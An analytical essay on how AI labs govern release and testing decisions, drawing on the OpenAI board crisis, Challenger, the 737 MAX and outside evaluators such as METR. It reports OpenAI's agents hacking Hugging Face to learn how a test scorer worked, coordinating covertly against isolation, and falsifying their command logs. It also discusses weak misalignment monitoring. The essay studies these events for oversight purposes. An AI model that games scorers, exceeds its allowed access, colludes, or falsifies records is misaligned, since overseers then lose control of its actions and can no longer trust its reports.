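In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Investors had no vote on it, and OpenAI had advised them to view their investment as something like a donation. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

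The directors gave the staff little further explanation. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to lose money because his dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors pressed for his return, and some looked into suing the board.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. By Monday it had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory at Microsoft, with jobs for any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his part in the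 dismissal, also signed.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could keep working together, on Microsoft's computers and under the chief executive the board had just dismissed. Without the offer, they would have had to look for jobs separately, and many might have stayed. If the directors had held out, they would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff, while much the same work continued at Microsoft.

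The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. The lawyers concluded that the board acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work.

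We therefore can't infer from the episode what would happen if a board refused to release a particular model and published alarming test results to explain why. Many of the employees who signed letters in 2026 might support such a board. But a long halt would threaten the value of their shares, and a rival could again offer them jobs. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

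### What makes a refusal hold

A board can't stop a launch it doesn't know about. Toner later said that she and OpenAI's other directors learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors also need evidence to persuade others. In 2023, OpenAI's board asked hundreds of employees to accept a costly decision almost entirely on trust.

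The people who can stop a project should also have nothing to gain from approving it. Anthropic's trustees are more independent in this sense than its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the officer knows far more about the models. Independence and knowledge often conflict because people learn most about a project by working on it. The internal auditors Schuett proposes are one way to get both, since they work inside the company but report to its board.

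Someone who refuses also needs protection against dismissal. Under European Union law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer no such protection. In 2023, most of the OpenAI directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats in the settlement, which may discourage their successors from trying something similar.

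Finally, somebody has to accept the financial loss from stopping a project. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of the company, but investors and employees held about three quarters of the shares at the restructuring, and the company can't operate without its employees. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well. They welcomed a six-week delay in November, but nobody knows how they would react to a six-month delay. At Meta, Zuckerberg could accept such a loss for all the shareholders, so it would be hard for anyone else to reverse a halt he wanted or start one he opposed.

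These conditions affect behaviour even when nobody uses the power to refuse. A chief executive who expects the board to give in to a threatened walkout has little reason to obey its decisions. If the board can withstand a walkout, perhaps because it has published its evidence and the owners support it, the chief executive is more likely to comply and a walkout is less likely.

### The case for one executive

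Many managers would object to all these committees. When several groups share responsibility for safety, each can assume another has dealt with a problem. Schuett cites this criticism of the three lines of defence: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Extra layers of oversight also take time and money. A chief executive can stop a training run within minutes of an alarm, while a committee may have to schedule a meeting first.

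Britain drew a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, British banks have had to make a named senior manager personally accountable for each important area. That manager can't escape blame by pointing to a vote, and regulators know whom to question.

This objection is right about responsibility, and Schuett largely agrees with it. He advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for a model's risks between executives, because that would dilute it, and he would make the chief risk officer solely accountable for the risk management process. But a company can hold one person responsible for a decision to go ahead and still let others block it. If no one else can block it, the company relies on the executive in charge of the model to want to stop, and that executive is usually under pressure to launch.

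Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme for more than thirty years, is probably the best example of a single powerful executive keeping a dangerous technology safe. He was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe, and the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, which made it hard for either to overrule him. Since 1982, his successors have had eight-year terms. Rickover also had no shareholders, and he didn't risk losing staff to a competitor when he delayed a submarine. An AI company can't reproduce all of these conditions, but it could give its head of safety a fixed term and no shares, and keep each new model locked until that person approves it.

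## How do decision gates fail?

NASA had a decision gate before every space shuttle launch. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, managers at three higher levels reviewed the certificates, and a senior official at headquarters gave the final approval. In January 1986, Challenger passed all of these reviews, then broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

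Decision gates fail in several ways, usually after warning signs. People at NASA, Boeing and OpenAI missed or discounted signs that a company could look for in its own reviews.

### Having to prove the danger

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch temperature would be about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. That evening, Thiokol advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that such a rule might ground the shuttle until April.

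Hardy also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company effectively had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

"We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In a normal review, Thiokol had to prove that it was ready. That night Lund and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail and couldn't find any. He didn't realise until days later that the burden of proof had reversed.

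The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. If a shuttle launch has a 20% chance of disaster, nobody can prove that it is safe or that it will fail, so the side that has to prove its case loses. The launch goes ahead if the people who want to wait have to prove that it will fail.

The evidence against launching was also stronger than anyone at the meeting knew. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link to temperature. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about one in 300.

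Reviewers can detect a reversed burden of proof by checking whether the case for going ahead consists mainly of weaknesses in the case for stopping. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected to launching Challenger, recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the private discussion. NASA staff had asked him to quantify his concern, and he had no numbers. An AI company reverses the burden in the same way when it asks its safety team to show that a model will cause harm. OpenAI did the opposite in August 2026, when it acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

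### Exceptions that become normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the decision to years of earlier approvals, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. The boosters' designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When hot gas began to erode them, engineers studied each case and found a reason to accept it. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight.

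In 1984, for example, NASA accepted that a flight might erode a ring by up to 0.090 inches, because a test ring had held with 0.095 inches missing. The next year, a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy then placed a formal constraint on all later launches, but he could also waive it, and he did so six times in a row. The officials above him who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

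A standard can become much looser through a series of small changes, none of which looks reckless. If reviewers accept 10% more damage at each review than at the last, by the tenth they accept 2.6 times as much as the original standard allowed.

Vaughan explains why capable engineers didn't see this happening. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which suggested to them that they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as expected. The formal reviews didn't correct the mistake, because senior officials depended on the project's own analysis. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own process.

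The commission put more blame on individual managers and poor communication. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and changed many of its procedures, yet in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank during launches. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the second accident is good evidence that replacing people was not enough.

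The clearest sign of NASA's drift was its series of waivers. Any organisation can count its exceptions and compare each new case with the original standard as well as with the previous case. An AI company that compares a model's misbehaviour only with its predecessor's could drift in the same way.

### A checker who depends on the checked

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe in March 2017.

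Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA delegates part of certification to manufacturers, whose "authorised representatives" act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

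Business Jet Traveler reported that congressional investigators found several cases in which these representatives did not tell the FAA about safety concerns. In 2016, one raised a concern inside Boeing, but it never reached the FAA and didn't lead to an adequate design change. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

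The FAA has good reasons to delegate work to Boeing. The company's engineers know its aircraft better than officials do, and the agency could not easily hire enough experts to replace them. The FAA has delegated work for decades, during which flying became much safer. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats that defence as proof that the rules were flawed. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died", according to Good Morning America. Democratic staff wrote the report, but members of both parties supported a law later that year that gave the FAA more control over the representatives who do its delegated work.

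Boeing had a warning two years before the first crash, when 39% of the representatives who replied to a 2016 company survey said they perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An AI company could ask its safety reviewers the same questions every few months and send the answers straight to its board.

A checker that relies on the organization it checks for money or information can lose its independence even without direct pressure. NASA's safety office relied on the agency for its funding and authority, and Vaughan notes that it could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

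### A gate that people skip or rush

In the early 2020s, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

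Microsoft could run the test without the board's approval because the requirement was only a written rule, and no technical control enforced it. OpenAI's directors were no better informed. One learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman.

People can also skip a gate by deciding that it doesn't apply. In *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*, Peters reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety board review unnecessary for another model. A written exemption, signed by the lawyers and sent to the board, would have settled the matter in minutes. If nobody can produce an approval or an exemption, somebody has probably skipped the gate.

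The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests under its new safety framework into a single week so that it could release the model in May, on a date its leaders had already chosen. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the tests had met the framework's requirements, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

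Both accounts could be true. A team can complete every required test in a week and still have no time to repeat one that gives a surprising result. The party invitations are a more useful sign than the number of days, because they suggest that nobody expected the results to change the date. Before testing starts, a company can ask which result would postpone the launch, and by how long. If nobody has an answer, the tests won't work as a gate.

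### Warnings that don't reach the decider

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By then, OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks. The timeline below is from OpenAI's technical report.

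| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Security staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An outage led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, repaired it and let hacking tests resume on July 7 |
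| July 11 to 13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the main attack on Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| July 17 | OpenAI had heard that an unknown attacker had breached Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Each team had some of the evidence. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' messages to one another or understand why they mattered. Suppose one test in 100 goes badly out of control, and each of three signs is five times as likely in such a test as in an ordinary one. A team that sees one sign should put the risk at about 5%, and may reasonably carry on. If the signs are independent, someone who sees all three should put it at about 56%.

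Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe multiple missed chances to spot what was going on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But METR's investigators, whose access OpenAI limited, did not examine how the company responded, so the only detailed account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report showed little reflection on the company's decision making and safety culture.

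No gate that OpenAI has described covered this stage. A release review would not have applied to the main model, which was for internal research only. The framework's rules for development at the Critical level did not help either, because OpenAI did not announce that a model might have reached that level until August. The company therefore did not have to show that it could run the test safely before doing so.

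Staff came closest to operating a gate when they let the test continue on June 27 and restarted testing on July 7. Both times, the default was to continue unless somebody objected. If a named person had needed to read an explanation of the July 5 incident before approving the restart, that person could have asked what the agents had been doing and whether any other team had seen it. Instead, responders repaired the software within two days, before anyone in charge understood the agents' behaviour. A quick repair with no explanation of the cause is a sign that a warning has not reached people senior enough in the organisation.

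OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause work after such an incident and who must approve resuming it. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But an earlier alert would not guarantee that staff stopped the test, since they received an alert on June 27 and let the test run.

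### A threshold that moves

A company can also get through its own gate by changing the requirements. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers for which its safety framework sets thresholds. It released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as its rules for model behavior and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Its previous models had scored "medium" for persuasion, which was low enough for release, so there is no good evidence that the new models would have failed.

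The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers is harder to dismiss. Anthropic made the change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Its reasoning may well be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old standard in time for the release.

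A company studies a rule most closely when it is about to apply it, and is most likely to find real mistakes then, so the timing of the changes alone doesn't prove a bad motive. Their direction is better evidence. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, five in a row would loosen it only about 3% of the time. Companies do sometimes act against their own convenience. Anthropic, for example, declared that it had met its threshold for automated research only four months after narrowing the definition.

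A company could remove most of the suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change. If it can't wait that long, it could publish the new model's results against both versions of the rule and let an independent reviewer decide whether the old version was mistaken.

### Is a bad gate worse than none?

Critics can cite these cases to argue that gates mainly give false assurance. According to Vaughan, NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. Passengers boarded the 737 MAX partly because the FAA had certified it. Without a certificate, airlines and pilots might have asked Boeing harder questions.

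A weak gate can do harm if engineers check less carefully because they rely on it. Suppose engineers catch 50% of dangerous models when they know nobody will check their work, but only 20% when they rely on a later review. If the review catches 60% of the dangerous models that reach it, the company catches 68% in total, compared with 50% without a review. If the review catches only 30%, the total falls to 44%. With these numbers, the review has to catch more than 37.5% to improve on having no review.

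Defenders of gates reply that we know about many of these failures only because there was a rule to break. Without the Deployment Safety Board, Microsoft's test in India would have been an ordinary product trial, and nobody would have had to explain it. Disasters also attract more attention than successful refusals. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not shown that it was safe. People remember her decision mainly because other countries approved the drug, and thousands of babies there were born with severe defects.

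The defenders of decision gates have the better argument where someone outside the project looks for broken rules and can act on what they find, but the critics are right about gates that nobody inspects. For example, NASA's problem reports had listed the launch constraint on the boosters since July 1985, yet the officials who approved Challenger's launch learned of it only after the accident.

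## What do outside reviewers add?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR, which had read both versions, made the difference public. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

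Anthropic hadn't published anything false, and it thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a doubling of progress is one way for its models to cross its threshold for automated research, so readers had reason to care how close Anthropic was to it. Anthropic's internal reviewers could see the same figures, but they work for the company that chose the wording.

Outsiders review AI companies in four main ways, which require very different access.

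| Role | Access it needs | What it can reveal that an internal team may not |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, preferably without its usual refusals, and time to use it | Weaknesses the developer's testers didn't think of, and how rival models compare |
| Reviewing a risk report | The unredacted report and answers from the people who wrote it | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, or a public version that is too reassuring |
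| Working inside the company | Tools, records and conversations with staff, over months | Problems during training, and rules that staff don't follow |
| Investigating an incident | Complete logs, the models involved and the staff who responded | Causes that embarrass the company |

### Testing a finished model

Governments do much of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models from leading developers, often before release. In 2025, the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day.

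In April 2026, the British institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few company employees are allowed to see.

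Neither institute can stop a release, and both depend on companies for access to models. The US executive order of June 2026 left early access voluntary. When the US government had OpenAI and Anthropic restrict models that month, it did not use any power held by its testers. A worrying test result therefore matters only if the company or an official outside the institutes acts on it.

Private groups test models too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies might start running without their developers' knowledge or control. No internal team could have compared the four companies' models, because rivals don't show one another their unreleased work.

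### METR's review of a risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. It read unredacted drafts and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. However, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

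Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post explaining the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It supported this with eight smaller claims, including that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

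The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each increase in its capabilities weakens the case for using it. Two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

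Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the risk was high, and that the methods find a low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If they also miss a high risk 70% of the time, a finding of low risk lowers the chance of a high risk only to about 16%. If they miss it 10% of the time, the same finding lowers that chance to under 3%.

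The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and can't judge by how much because the examples are still not public.

METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could not discover problems that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but didn't change any conclusions.

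### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

Their report contained much that OpenAI's did not. METR described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up research on how to fool the test's scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Some learned to falsify the record of which commands they had run, and the investigators found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. TheZvi complained that OpenAI treated all this as unimportant in its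 report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded both the first signs of trouble in late May and its own response to the incident. The three investigators could therefore describe how the agents had organised themselves, but could not establish how training had led to this behaviour or whether staff should have stopped it sooner.

OpenAI also selected the records. In their second report to the company, the investigators pointed out gaps in them, and on the last visit OpenAI provided a much more complete set. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened and of the agents' aims then "shifted greatly". If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have published a less accurate account in good faith. METR praised OpenAI's willingness to share more, but that willingness is a weak safeguard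 when the missing records look worse than the ones already provided.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not use. They could read its actions and explanations, but they couldn't run it again with one circumstance changed. For instance, they couldn't give it only tasks it could solve honestly and see whether it still cheated. They therefore had good evidence of the agents' stated reasons, but much weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour or how often it would recur.

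Finally, the three had far too much to read. Even working ten hours a day on nothing else, they would have had about eight minutes for each of some 1,300 very long transcripts. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Much of this reading went to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

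A conclusion that rests on thousands of messages can hold despite many reading errors. A rare event is easier to miss, and if the AI readers overlooked one, the investigators might never have known to look for it. Small random samples help, but the estimates are imprecise. In 30 randomly chosen runs, nine agents had taken on work that originated with a single coordinating agent, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

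### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct what an evaluator already inside the company might have noticed at the time. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

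Such evaluators might be especially useful when several teams each have part of a warning, as at OpenAI before the attack. An evaluator who can read several teams' records and isn't working to their deadlines has a better chance of putting the parts together.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six people equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

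Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses use Claude.

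The other companies that signed the White House accord in September made a looser commitment. The accord doesn't require employee-like access, so an outside auditor can meet its terms by visiting once a year and reading what the company provides.

METR published its first high-access study of Anthropic on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under the older, stricter terms, Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review. The new terms gave METR more freedom to publish, but also let it see far more information that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

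Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals move faster, but it is also convenient, because the same information is very valuable to Anthropic. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

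In September, before that assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outsiders should publish their evidence, not just their verdicts. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods yet for measuring the danger. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy what works, scientists with different incentives can join in, and readers can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. She wrote that a careful reader of the report on the Hugging Face attack could interpret it about as well as she could.

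Readers of the November assessment can't check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Anthropic could show the same material to a second group and let it publish whether it agrees with METR, without revealing any more to competitors.

### What happened when banks had supervisors inside

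Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. In the United States, teams of government examiners work year-round on each of the largest banks, often in the bank's offices. They can demand any record, fine the bank, order it to change its practices, and remove managers.

There is good evidence that this kind of supervision reduces risk. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors quit. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions under that office then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans but grew just as fast and were just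 as profitable.

Supervisors can also become too close to the banks they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its staff had missed so much. He found that they deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee said the deference set in within weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She said it was punishing her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflicts of interest, but the New York Fed denied this. Her secret recordings showed colleagues treating Goldman very gently.

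Even a large team of reviewers can look in the wrong place. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. More than 100 examiners were working inside the bank, but none was stationed in the unit responsible. Supervisors may also find problems but not insist that the bank fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Regulators now usually move the chief examiner of a large bank to another post after about five years.

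Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with banks is misleading. METR has no government powers, and it had only about 35 employees, few of them working on evaluations, to watch a company with thousands of staff. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The people who know best where to look have often worked beside the people they will be checking. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR.

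METR has told the public several things that Anthropic's own reports did not make clear, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR also has an advantage over bank supervisors, who keep most of their findings secret. If METR became too lenient, outsiders could notice it in what METR published, provided it was allowed to publish enough.

### Pay, choice and dismissal

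A reviewer is independent if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion, publish it, and keep its access. Review arrangements in late 2026 differ mainly in who controls these conditions.

| | METR inside Anthropic | The investigation at OpenAI | US and UK institutes | US bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, with some free use of AI models | Donors, with about $400,000 of free use of AI models | Taxpayers | The Federal Reserve, or compulsory fees from banks |
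| Who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government | The government |
| Who controls publication? | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The government, within agreements with companies | The government, which keeps most findings secret |
| Can the company end access? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the reviewer block a step? | No | No | No | Often |

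An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays reviewers. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories and changed the rules for a randomly chosen group. Auditors in that group were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely than other auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in their group then polluted less.

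AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let somebody else assign the evaluators. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. METR refuses cash from the companies it evaluates, but Gyges objects that free use of their models is also worth money. He also traces $10 million that METR received through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Neither link shows that METR has softened a finding, but a bank's auditor would have to avoid both.

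A company's power to suppress a review can be as harmful as its power to pay for one. Suppose each competent reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A company that commissions five independent reviews has a 67% chance that at least one will clear the model, and if it can choose which reviews to publish, it can release only the favorable ones. It can't publish selectively if it has to announce each review before the work begins and has no veto over the result.

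Reviewers who can lose their access may also censor themselves. METR acknowledged that, while editing its report on OpenAI, it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has committed itself so publicly that expelling METR would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. METR would be better protected if someone other than the company's managers appointed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

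No outside reviewer in AI can block a decision by refusing approval. Their comments also tend to come late. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date on which the report assessed the company's models. Several bills in Congress would require outside evaluation, but none is law.

A reviewer can have a strong effect without the power to block anything. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can't ground an aircraft, but it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, whether or not the airline agrees. It can demand records and publishes its own findings, and the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. METR has called for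 independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Anthropic could give METR more influence, without waiting for a law or giving METR a vote, by holding back each new model until METR had reported on it. Anthropic's executives could still overrule METR, but they would first have to read its objections and explain in writing why they were going ahead.

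## What would make gates bind every competitor?

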